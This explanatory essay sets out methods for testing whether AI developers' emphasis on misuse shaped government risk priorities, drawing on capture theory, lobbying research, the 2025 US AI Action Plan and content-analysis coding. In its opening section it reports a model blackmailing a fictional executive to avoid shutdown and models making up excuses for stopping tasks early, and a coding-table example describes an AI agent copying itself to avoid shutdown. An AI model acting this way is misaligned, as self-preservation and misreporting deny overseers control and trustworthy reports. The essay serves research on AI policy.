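# How to test whether AI companies' framing shaped governments' AI risk priorities

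## What is being tested, and why agreement between companies and governments proves little

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments that want to limit the dangers of these systems must choose which to work on first, and their choices show in their documents, rules, budgets, staff and tests. The weight a government gives one kind of AI risk over others is its *risk priority*. Officials usually know less about the systems than the companies do, so they ask the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study of technology regulation, points out that the dominant firms supplying this expertise have interests of their own.

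Much of the argument about those priorities depends on the distinction between misuse and misalignment. *Misuse risk* is harm from people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose, as when a terrorist group gets a model to help it make a biological weapon. *Misalignment risk* is harm from an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an example of misalignment from an Anthropic experiment. A model in a simulated company read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail the executive into cancelling the shutdown. Milder cases occur in everyday work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the writer reports seeing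 models make up excuses for stopping before they finish a task.

The distinction between the two is less clear than the examples suggest. A speaker in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that misuse poses very different governance problems depending on who misuses the system. A developer's own executives or a government could do so. The claim at issue here concerns misuse by outsiders.

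### The claim and its three links

Some observers suspect that AI companies talked governments into worrying about misuse. Spelled out, the suspicion has three links:

1. Developers stressed the danger of outsiders misusing their systems more than the dangers that arise from the systems themselves.
2. Governments gave misuse a leading place among AI risks.
3. Governments did so because developers had stressed it.

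It is easy to document the first two and assume the third. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, avoids this mistake when it considers a related argument, that talk of AI wiping out humanity lets companies steer public debate towards future risks. It asks first whether the pattern exists, and then whether the supposed cause produced it. For instance, the paper accepts that companies call for self-regulation but denies that the supposed cause explains this, since firms in for-profit markets commonly behave that way.

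There is some evidence that developers favoured talk of misuse, but it is patchy. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 444 sentences from the risk sections of annual reports that 50 US-listed companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission for 2024. Consistent with the claim, the ten largest technology firms in the sample often attributed AI's risks to society to third parties, such as people misusing their models, and rarely acknowledged their own part in developing the technology. But companies write these filings for investors, have to disclose only what is material to the business, and may avoid mentioning their own systems' faults for fear of lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic were then private companies and filed no such reports. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, so the misuse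 in these filings is mostly fraud and hacking rather than biological weapons.

Developers' safety documents give a more mixed picture. According to *Brainrot* (2026), a survey of what the AI safety field works on, corporate safety initiatives considered malicious actors from early on and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction over the past two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading developers' frameworks for handling severe risks. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber capabilities, but also advanced autonomous behaviour by the AI itself, and several developers added sections on misalignment in 2025. Anyone who says that companies stressed misuse therefore has to specify which companies, when, and to whom.

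Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that executives played up the chance that their own products would destroy civilisation in order to draw attention away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. As evidence that this worked, he cites Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, who repeated the words of an industry-backed open letter in September 2023, a few months after it appeared, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence suggests that the companies influenced her, but she may also have found the warning persuasive on its merits, or heard it from the academics who signed the same letter.

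The CSIS primer says policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse and less aware of misalignment, but offers no measurement to support this. In 2025, the British and US governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Many people took this as a sign of the same pattern, but an office's name is weak evidence of how it spends its time.

A developer may want attention on bad actors because many of the obvious remedies, such as policing, sanctions and controls on laboratory supplies, then fall on criminals and terrorists. If the danger lies in the system itself, the remedies fall on whoever built it, through limits on training or a requirement to prove safety before release. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an AI ethics researcher, interviewed for the study, who summarized the companies' message to policymakers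 as "you should regulate it away from us because that's not our thing." The researcher was talking about uses such as policing, warfare and surveillance, not misalignment, but the same reasoning applies.

It applies only in part, because a government that takes misuse seriously can also make expensive demands of developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the structured argument a developer would need to justify releasing a model. The argument must show that misuse risk is tolerably low, either because the model lacks the dangerous capability or because safeguards keep threat actors from using it, which is a heavy burden for a company to invite. Kayser-Bril finds a commercial motive for the opposite message, so a plausible motive is weak evidence of what companies said, and weaker still of whether it influenced governments.

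### Influence, preference attainment and capture

People often confuse framing, influence and preference attainment. *Framing* means presenting an issue so that one cause, danger or remedy stands out over others. A frame can be honest, and it can fail to persuade anyone. *Influence* is a causal effect, meaning that the official decision would have been different without the company's action. *Preference attainment* is how closely a policy matches what a group wanted, whatever the reason for the match. For example, if a company wants governments to worry about cyberattacks, and they do so only because a foreign intelligence service has just broken into a ministry, the company has attained its preference without influencing the decision.

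*Regulatory capture* is a stronger charge than influence. The standard modern definition comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Their *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) defines capture as an outcome or process in which regulation, as written or applied, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." They argue that an industry's benefiting from a rule is not enough to show capture, since the benefit may come from coincidence, mistakes, or bureaucratic drift, or may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

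Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things. The first is an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn. The second is evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error. They apply it strictly even to their best American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. Although a senior Justice Department official told Congress in 1975 that regulatory agencies generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated, Carpenter and Moss doubt that anyone proved the industry caused the policy.

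Companies can therefore influence policy without capturing it. Suppose a developer shows officials test results in which its model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, and the officials fund research on biological misuse with money they had planned to spend elsewhere. The developer has influenced policy, but it has captured policy only if the public lost by the change, and the public may well have gained. Wei and colleagues likewise argue that some industry participation in AI policy is inevitable and desirable, because regulators need the technical knowledge. A researcher can test whether companies shaped a risk priority without settling how much a government ought to worry about misuse, a question on which experts disagree. The researcher still has to test the causal part of the standard, which is the hardest part.

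Carpenter's chapter in the volume, *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), explains that several generations of studies showed that agency decisions correlated with the wishes of the regulated industry, but few could show that the correlation meant capture. Officials might have been representing a constituency or giving rational weight to some other feature of the firms, or the public's interest might have matched the industry's on that point. Carpenter calls the field's standards of evidence "rather low."

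Carpenter and Moss recount how a prediction of regulatory capture came to be treated as proof of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a body got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the Commission, but it proves only that one interested observer expected them to. A leaked strategy memo from an AI company would have the same weakness, because it would be good evidence of what the company intended but no evidence that it had influenced a government.

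In the other episode, the economist George Stigler told researchers to find out who gains from a regulation and infer its true purpose from that. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed." The same problem applies to risk priorities, because some AI company will welcome whatever risks a government chooses to prioritize.

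### Three ways to measure influence, and how each goes wrong

Political scientists who study lobbying have faced this problem for decades. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorts their methods into three and describes the faults of each. Influence is hard to measure partly because it can take many routes. A group can lobby officials directly, campaign to change public opinion, help to choose who holds office, or be so important to the economy that officials anticipate its wishes. It can also act before there is a proposal to lobby about. A researcher who sees a draft law pass with hardly any lobbying might conclude that companies did not influence it, when they had already shaped the text. Risk priorities are especially open to this early influence, because officials often form them before they draft anything.

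**Process tracing** tests rival explanations of one decision against detailed evidence of the steps that led to it. Interest-group researchers look at what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and whether the outcome reflected its wishes. Dür's leading example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the part the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large firms, played in the Single European Act. Her evidence was the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in decisions, and the timing.

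The method tends to understate influence because the record is always incomplete, and researchers can mistake what Dür calls "the absence of proof" for "proof of absence." Suppose a company changed a government's priority in four steps: a private meeting took place, an official changed their mind, a draft was changed, and that change survived into the final text. Suppose also that each step independently had a 70 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaving a trace that a researcher could find. The chance of finding all four traces would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, so a researcher who required the whole chain would miss real influence about three times out of four.

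Process tracers can also misjudge influence by setting the threshold for it in the wrong place. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that blocked a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The study rated the forum as not particularly influential because its influence was limited to technical questions. Process tracers can also overestimate influence, since much of their evidence comes from interviews, and lobbyists may have reasons to exaggerate what they achieved.

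**Attributed influence** is what the groups themselves, their rivals or outside experts report when a researcher asks them who has influence. Asking is the simplest method and can cover every route of influence, including private ones, but it measures perceptions. When Dür and a colleague studied European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, and business lobbyists complained about the non-governmental organisations. Experts may repeat the received view that big companies are powerful, or pass on earlier studies' findings as if they were fresh evidence.

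Measuring **preference attainment** means comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. In one version that Dür reviews, by Schneider and Baltz, the score is the difference between two distances:

$$\text{score} = |C - G_0| - |C - G_1|$$

Here $C$ is the group's ideal position, $G_0$ is the government's initial position and $G_1$ is its final one. On a scale (again invented), 0 means that a government's AI safety work is all about misalignment, and 100 means that it is all about misuse. If a company wants 90 and the government moves from 50 to 80, the score is 40 − 10, or 30, so it looks as though the company moved policy by 30 points.

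The score would also be 30 if the company had never contacted the government and the government's own security agencies had done all the persuading. Unless the researcher removes other forces that pushed the same way, the formula counts their effects as the company's influence. The method therefore tends to overstate influence, and agreement between companies and governments proves little. A large sample does not cancel out a cause that pushes in the same direction every time, as a shared worry about national security might, although some of the studies Dür reviews assume that other causes will cancel out across many cases.

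The method can also miss influence. If the company had won the officials over before they wrote anything down, the government might start and finish at 85, and the score would be zero. But the method can detect influence that left no paper trail, which is where process tracing is weakest. Dür therefore recommends using the two together, so that their biases may offset each other. He warns that this is not a complete solution, because it requires more data, usually leaves time for fewer cases, and leaves open what to believe when the methods disagree.

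### How far research on AI policy has got

Research on industry influence over AI policy is young, and so far most of it describes how companies could exert that influence. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees were mostly American and came from government, academia, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for advocacy and 10 for influence through academic research. A policy expert at a British think tank described companies hosting workshops for policymakers that framed which AI harms were salient, which is very close to the behaviour being tested here.

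The number 15 should be interpreted cautiously, however, because the interviewer showed people a table of possible mechanisms that included agenda-setting before asking which mattered most. The sample was also not random. The interviews measure what Dür calls attributed influence, and the observers attributing it read the same press coverage and academic papers. Most of the agenda-setting that interviewees described had little to do with misuse. Companies warned of an arms race with China, or presented safety as being in conflict with innovation, to argue for less regulation of any kind. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured.

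For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and coded 100 news stories for them. They took 25 of the stories from a pool of reports about capture that experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances, but the results depended heavily on how the stories were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' stories and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The coding also required considerable judgement. Two people read each story independently, and on the first pass they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

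The team's coders applied the category "Government adopting industry framing" when officials adopted or repeated positions that industry favoured, or considered only those, while ignoring or diminishing others. Coders can see from a news story that an official and a company take the same position, but they can seldom see whether the official took it from the company. In practice, then, the category records agreement, although its name implies influence. The team also lists 11 recurring narratives that speakers used to justify capture, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation. None of them is about misuse, although the one on national interest includes warnings about national security. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not address correlations or causal effects between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes.

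A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied more research and legal sources. This complicates the view that companies overwhelm officials with expertise, but the study leaves out private meetings and does not show what agencies did with the comments.

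The Wei and Birhane studies share a weakness that more interviews or news stories would not fix. Neither team measured a government's risk priority at two dates, so neither can show that a priority changed, let alone why. They also had no comparison, such as a government that heard little from the companies or an issue on which the companies kept silent, to help judge what officials would have done anyway. And an expert might form the same impression, or a reporter give the same account of a meeting, whether the company changed the official's mind or the official already agreed.

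## Writing down the rival explanations and what each predicts

A researcher who writes down the rival explanations, and what each predicts, before opening the records can avoid treating every result as support for the same suspicion. Suppose that a government's AI plan and a developer's submission both put biological weapons near the top of their lists of risks. Someone who suspects the developer will take this as proof of lobbying, but if the two documents had disagreed, the same person could have concluded that the lobbying happened in private.

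A dated file of predictions lets readers check whether an explanation predicted the evidence or was fitted to it afterwards. Fairfield and Charman (2019) argue in *A Dialogue with the Data* that researchers can move back and forth between theory and evidence without formal devices for separating exploration from testing. In their approach, a memo favours lobbying over a rival explanation if the memo is more probable where lobbying occurred, no matter when the researcher thought of lobbying. The logic is sound, but researchers estimate these probabilities by judgement, and someone who has already read the memo can easily decide that a favourite explanation predicted it all along. The main events in AI policy made headlines, so nobody can come to the subject entirely fresh, but a researcher can still write predictions for records that remain closed, such as emails that a freedom-of-information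 request might release.

The researcher will think of new explanations while working through the evidence. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, advise adding each new explanation to the list and using the original background knowledge to judge how plausible it was at the start. The researcher then compares it with the others on all the evidence, including the evidence that suggested it, so that each item is counted once.

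### Making the explanations exclude one another

Bennett and colleagues consider statements like "Company lobbying mattered" too vague to test. This one leaves open whether lobbying was the main cause or a minor one, whether it worked alone or only together with something else, and by what steps it worked. They want each hypothesis to be specific enough for a researcher to "mentally inhabit" the world it describes and judge how likely each piece of evidence would be in that world.

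The explanations also have to exclude one another, because evidence supports an explanation only in comparison with a rival. If a defence ministry paper had warned of AI-assisted biological weapons years before any developer did, it would be strong evidence against the idea that developers introduced the worry, but it would not show whether developers later copied the ministry or reached the same worry on their own.

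*Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (2017) raises the objection that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science. Bennett and colleagues reply that whole explanations can exclude one another even when they share causes. Their example is research on mass protest against dictatorships, which considers two possible causes: independent religious and nationalist leaders, and stolen elections. One explanation treats the leaders as the central cause, and a second treats stolen elections as central. A third says protest requires both. A fourth says protest requires the leaders, and a stolen election makes it larger and more likely. The fifth says each cause independently increases the chance of protest. At most one of the five can be true, although three of them involve both causes.

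The reply is convincing, but it leaves many more explanations to consider. Five possible causes can combine in 31 ways (2⁵ − 1), even before anyone specifies how the causes in each combination work together. Bennett and colleagues therefore advise starting with simple explanations and adding complicated ones only if the evidence suggests they would explain a good deal more.

### The five explanations

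Five simple explanations cover most of what people have in mind when they discuss whether developers persuaded governments to worry about misuse. Each includes a statement of what would have happened otherwise.

1. *Company influence.* Developers persuaded officials to put misuse ahead of other AI risks. If the developers had kept silent, officials would have given misuse clearly less weight.
2. *Prior concern.* Officials put misuse first because of their own security work, and developers came to stress it separately, for their own reasons. If the developers had kept silent, the priority would have been the same.
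3. *Copying.* Officials set the priority first, and developers then took up the government's language to please it. If officials had chosen a different priority, developers would have echoed that one.
4. *Common source.* The same researchers, safety nonprofits, intelligence assessments or incidents moved both officials and developers. Without that source, both would have given misuse less weight.
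5. *Anticipation.* Officials chose misuse because they expected developers to accept it and to fight the alternatives. Developers did not have to ask. If the industry had mattered less to the economy, officials would have chosen differently.

As usually phrased, prior concern and copying could both be true, because a government has to hold a priority before anyone can copy it. The wording above distinguishes them by where the developers' emphasis came from, so the researcher has to study the companies' history as well as the government's, especially what a developer emphasized before officials revealed their priorities.

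If anticipation is the explanation, the companies influence the decision through their power rather than their framing. A researcher who found good evidence of anticipation would therefore have to reject the claim about framing, even though critics of corporate power might feel vindicated.

The theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be. This kind of power also leaves little trace of lobbying. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) draws on his idea to look for industry influence in the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared at six hearings on AI, held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. If developers introduced such an assumption and officials came to rank risks by it, that is company influence, even if it left little trace. If academics introduced it and both officials and developers absorbed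 it, the assumption is a common source of both groups' views.

The common source also has to be independent of the companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), for instance, describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit and draws on its member firms' expertise. A researcher who treated its papers as an outside source would count company influence as outside influence. It is therefore best to name the suspected source in advance, along with its date and funders.

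### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what a researcher should expect to find under each explanation. *Exposure* means how much contact a government has with US AI developers and how much it depends on them.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Staffing | Differences between governments | Issues where company and security interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company influence | Developers press the point first, and the official priority shifts after contact | Distinctive company phrases turn up in later official texts | People with recent company ties draft the key passages | Governments with more exposure give misuse more weight | Officials sometimes side with developers against their own security agencies |
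| Prior concern | Officials rank misuse high before developers press it | Official texts reuse the vocabulary of older security papers | Career security staff draft the key passages | Weight on misuse follows each government's threats and security agencies, whatever its exposure | Officials side with the security agencies |
| Copying | Official texts come first, and company texts change afterwards | Official phrases turn up in later company texts | Developers hire former officials who know what the government wants to hear | The same developer stresses different risks to different governments | Developers talk of security while asking for what suits them commercially, and officials do not give way |
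| Common source | Both sides shift soon after the same report, test or incident | Both sides cite a third text or share its phrases | Both sides recruit from the same research groups | Governments that received the source shift, whatever their exposure | Officials follow the source, whether or not developers like it |
| Anticipation | Officials soften their plans before developers object | Official and company texts need not share any phrases | Officials responsible for growth or industry can block drafts | Governments that depend on developers favour misuse, even if they seldom meet them | Officials avoid the issue, or choose what costs developers least, before anyone asks |

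These predictions are tendencies, and some cells separate the rival explanations better than others. Prior concern and copying both predict that official texts come first, so the government's timing cannot distinguish them. Staffing records are also ambiguous, since a ministry may hire someone from an AI company because it already worries about misuse, which would make the appointment a result of the priority rather than its cause.

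Exposure includes both contact with companies and dependence on them, which the researcher should record separately. Company influence requires contact, whereas anticipation requires only dependence. A government that relies heavily on American developers but rarely meets them is therefore a useful comparison. If it prioritises misuse risks as strongly as governments that meet those developers every month, persuasion becomes a less likely explanation.

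The last column should best distinguish company influence from prior concern, because the two predict different decisions there. But such conflicts are rarer than agreement and need careful handling.

### Stating a mixed explanation so that it can fail

Officials' own worries and companies' arguments may well have both shaped governments' priorities. One plausible combination is that officials chose a list of risks and companies then narrowed it. Stated that briefly, the explanation fits almost any outcome, because we could say that companies narrowed the list if it got shorter and that they were content with it if it didn't change.

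A falsifiable version of the claim that companies' framing shaped governments' priorities would say that officials had drawn up a list of AI risks to national security by a stated date, before developers lobbied on the subject. It would also say that developers then argued for dropping particular items, and that officials dropped those items but would have kept them if developers had not objected.

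This version fails if no such list existed by that date, if the list never shrank, if officials removed the items before developers spoke, or if they mostly removed items that developers wanted to keep. It is also weaker if a similar government with little company contact cut the same items at about the same time.

The shortened list of risks can match what developers wanted even if they did not influence it. In an invented example, officials start with eight risks and keep only the three that developers favoured. There are 56 ways to choose three risks from eight, so a random choice would produce this match less than 2 per cent of the time. But officials do not choose at random, and if their security agencies had already ranked the same three risks highest, the match was likely whatever the developers said. The researcher therefore needs the agencies' own ranking from before the lobbying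 began, and should focus on the risks on which agencies and developers disagreed.

### The direction of influence in 2025

A researcher could easily mistake the direction of influence in the case of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, because Trump set the plan's aim before anyone could comment on it. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's main order on AI, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 2 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for purposes that included national security. Section 4 gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve that policy.

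The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* followed on 6 February 2025. It repeated the aim of dominance and suggested twenty topics for comment, including cybersecurity, export controls, and national security and defence. The government later posted 10,068 responses on the website of NITRD, the federal office that collected them.

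In March, companies responded in the government's own terms. On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) supported efforts to strengthen America's "dominance and leadership" in AI and asked the government to test powerful models for uses in biological weapons and cyberattacks. A week later, OpenAI (2025) opened its letter with the order's policy sentence. The same day, Google also quoted the dominance phrase in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), but complained that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks." Tech Brew noted in *Everybody has opinions on Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan* that all three companies framed their proposals in terms of national security.

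The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, again set the goal of dominance and called for preventing AI from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors." The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has sections on biosecurity and on testing the most capable models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

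A researcher who compared only the March submissions with the July Plan would find a good match, and could explain it in at least three ways:

- Under company influence, officials read the submissions and adopted what they found there. Anthropic had asked for government testing of biological and cyber risks, and the Plan provided for it.
- Under prior concern, officials would have written much the same without the submissions. Axios, in *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), reported just before the deadline that officials had already made beating China a major priority.
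- Under copying, companies gave the government's words back to it, and the Plan then repeated words that had been the government's all along.

The three March submissions cannot have caused the government's aim of dominance, because Trump had signed it into policy in January, six weeks before the earliest of them. On this point, the visible influence ran from government to company. Groups other than companies also repeated the government's language. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, quoted the aim from the February request, since ARI (2025) uses that document's "AI dominance" rather than the January order's "global AI dominance." *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quoted the government's promise of American leadership, then argued that today's AI is "fundamentally insecure and unreliable." A group's use of the government's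 phrases is therefore very weak evidence of what the group wants.

OpenAI traced its proposals to an Economic Blueprint that it had released in January, before the request for comments. It may therefore have put existing wishes into the administration's language rather than invented requests to please the government. To test the stronger claim that OpenAI would have echoed whatever priority officials chose, a researcher would need to see what it had asked of the Biden administration.

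The January order also doesn't settle where the misuse sections came from. It named national security but did not mention misuse, cyberattacks or biological weapons, so officials could have taken those concerns from the March submissions or from earlier government work. Anthropic's own submission mentioned a 2024 national security memorandum and existing agreements under which the US AI Safety Institute worked with companies on testing. Even that earlier work is not a baseline free of company involvement, because developers had also been talking to the previous administration.

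A common source could also explain why companies and governments both focused on misuse. Anthropic cited the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report to support its expectation that AI would advance quickly in areas relevant to biological weapons and cybersecurity. Just Security compared a selection of the submissions and reported that two research centres, like Google, called for work with private laboratories on threats including chemical and biological ones. But Anthropic also cited its own tests, in which its latest model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Tran and colleagues found that businesses commenting on AI rules cite their own research more than anyone else's. If officials' drafts relied on Anthropic's results in particular, that would favour company influence over a common source.

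If the Plan names no companies, that is weak evidence against their influence, because everyone who responded to the request for comments had to agree that the government could reuse their words "without attribution." A company's own account can't settle the question either. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day as the Plan, says that many of the recommendations "reflect" the company's submission, which could mean that officials used the submission or only that they agreed with it. Anthropic also had an interest in looking influential. It did not get everything it wanted, since it had asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia sells to China, and the administration had recently moved to allow those exports.

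The Plan calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. This looks like a narrowing of the list of risks, but it is little evidence that companies caused it, because officials had signalled the cut before the companies wrote in. The January order had already called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas."

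The exchange continued after July. In October 2025, OpenAI praised the Plan for recognising how critical AI is to America's national interests. In December, Trump signed another order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which again tied AI leadership to national security and dominance. A researcher who read only those two documents might conclude that the president was following OpenAI, although Trump had already made the link in January.

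The fate of the AI Safety Institute is a better lead on company influence. Tech Brew wrote in the spring that Trump officials were reportedly preparing to gut it, and Anthropic asked them to preserve it. In July the Plan gave the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the lead in testing models for national security risks. If officials had meant to gut it, they changed their plans after the submissions arrived, which prior concern and copying do not readily explain. But the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had also asked them to keep the institute, and the report of their earlier intentions was second-hand. Drafts and emails between March and July could show whether officials changed their minds, and whose argument they had in front of them when they did.

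## Measuring risk priorities and how closely they match

To show that companies changed a government's risk priority, a researcher must measure that priority before and after the companies made their case. The usual method is content analysis, in which people or AI models assign each passage to a category under written rules and the researcher counts the results. The researcher can apply the same rules to company documents to measure what developers stressed. Quotations are not enough, because a long policy document contains a sentence to support almost any view of what its writers cared about.

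### From documents to coded passages

The choice of documents can determine the result. Defence ministries write about weapons and consumer regulators about fraud, so a researcher who compares a regulator's paper from 2022 with a ministry's from 2025 will find a shift towards misuse even if neither office has changed its priorities. It is safer to compare the same kind of document from the same office, such as two successive national AI strategies, and to write down the rule for including documents before reading them.

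Coding whole documents is quick, but it doesn't show how much attention each risk gets. A strategy with ten pages on biological weapons and one line on misalignment is coded as covering both. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) therefore applied a taxonomy designed for whole documents to short spans of text. A span could have several codes, such as one for a risk and another for the proposed remedy.

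The researcher also has to choose between counts and shares. Suppose a government's first strategy has 20 passages about risk, 10 of them on misuse, and its second has 40, with 15 on misuse. The count for misuse rose by half, while its share fell from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. The share is the better measure because priority means the weight of one risk relative to others, but the count is worth reporting too.

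Each passage needs two codes, one for the type of risk and one for whom the writer blames. The claim that companies' framing shaped governments' priorities is partly about blame, and a writer can blame the same biological attack on terrorists or on a developer's carelessness. The example passages below are invented.

| Passage | Type of risk | Who causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists could use AI models to design a pathogen. | Misuse | Outsiders |
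| Developers are releasing models that would help terrorists design a pathogen. | Misuse | Outsiders and developers |
| Future models may be able to design pathogens. | Dangerous capability | Nobody named |
| An AI agent could copy itself to avoid being shut down. | Misalignment | The AI system |
| Foreign spies could steal a trained model. | Security of AI systems | Outsiders |

Many studies borrow their list of risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 24 types of risk into seven domains. Category 4.3, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, is closest to the misuse that developers are said to have stressed. Category 7.1 covers misalignment, where AI pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Category 7.2, AI with dangerous capabilities, could belong with either, because a criminal might exploit the capability or the system might use it for its own ends. A researcher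 could make a government look preoccupied with misuse by counting 7.2 as misuse, so it is best to report the result with 7.2 counted each way.

### Checking the coders

If two people apply the same rules to the same passages and disagree, the counts mean little. Simple percentage agreement flatters coders when a category is rare, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

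$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In an invented test on 100 passages, two coders each mark 10 as being about misalignment, with only 4 in common. Their observed agreement is high, at 88 per cent, because it includes the 84 passages neither marked as well as the 4 both marked. Chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33. Kappa is low because the coders agree on only 4 of the 16 passages that at least one of them marked.

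AI models now do much of this coding, and on some questions they agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether each passage acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, which of MIT's 24 risks it was. On the first question, kappa between the model and each human coder ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between human coders. Identifying the specific risk is harder. The team had the model support each label with a quotation, and a person reviewed all the labels for a company before deciding which risks the company had acknowledged.

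*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) tested the harder task, though with broad categories. Its team sorted 300 reported harms by hand into MIT's seven domains and compared the results with those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model scored 0.90 on macro-averaged F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false ones and gives each category equal weight. But MIT's taxonomy puts misalignment in the same domain as systems that work badly, so a model could score well on the seven domains and still confuse an AI that resists its users with one that makes mistakes.

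Some studies don't report a formal statistic for agreement between coders. The US-China study, for example, relied on researchers' expertise and joint review instead. That can produce careful coding, but readers can't judge how much the results depend on who did the coding.

Coders can also agree with one another while measuring the wrong thing. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) studied submissions to the European Commission's consultation on its AI Act, 348 of which came with survey answers from the same organisations. An AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about AI safety. Its scores were almost identical over five runs, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99. But they had almost no correlation (0.03) with the organisations' own survey answers on safety. For concern about rights, the correlation was 0.18.

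Part of the gap comes from the design, because the model measured whether and how prominently a text expressed concern, whereas the survey measured how strong the concern was. But the gap also varied by type of organisation. Business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, by an average of one point on the six-point scale, while public authorities showed a smaller gap or the reverse. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat this as proof that the difference was strategic. Companies' public texts are the right thing to measure in a test of framing, because officials read them. They are a poor guide to what the companies privately believed, and the same caution applies to governments' published strategies, which are also written for an audience.

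### What the AGORA mapping found

The largest attempt to code AI policy by risk uses AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. The pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), mapped over 950 documents to MIT's list of risks. According to CSET, the researchers first compared five AI models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code the rest. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the project expanded to over 1,000 documents in April 2026.

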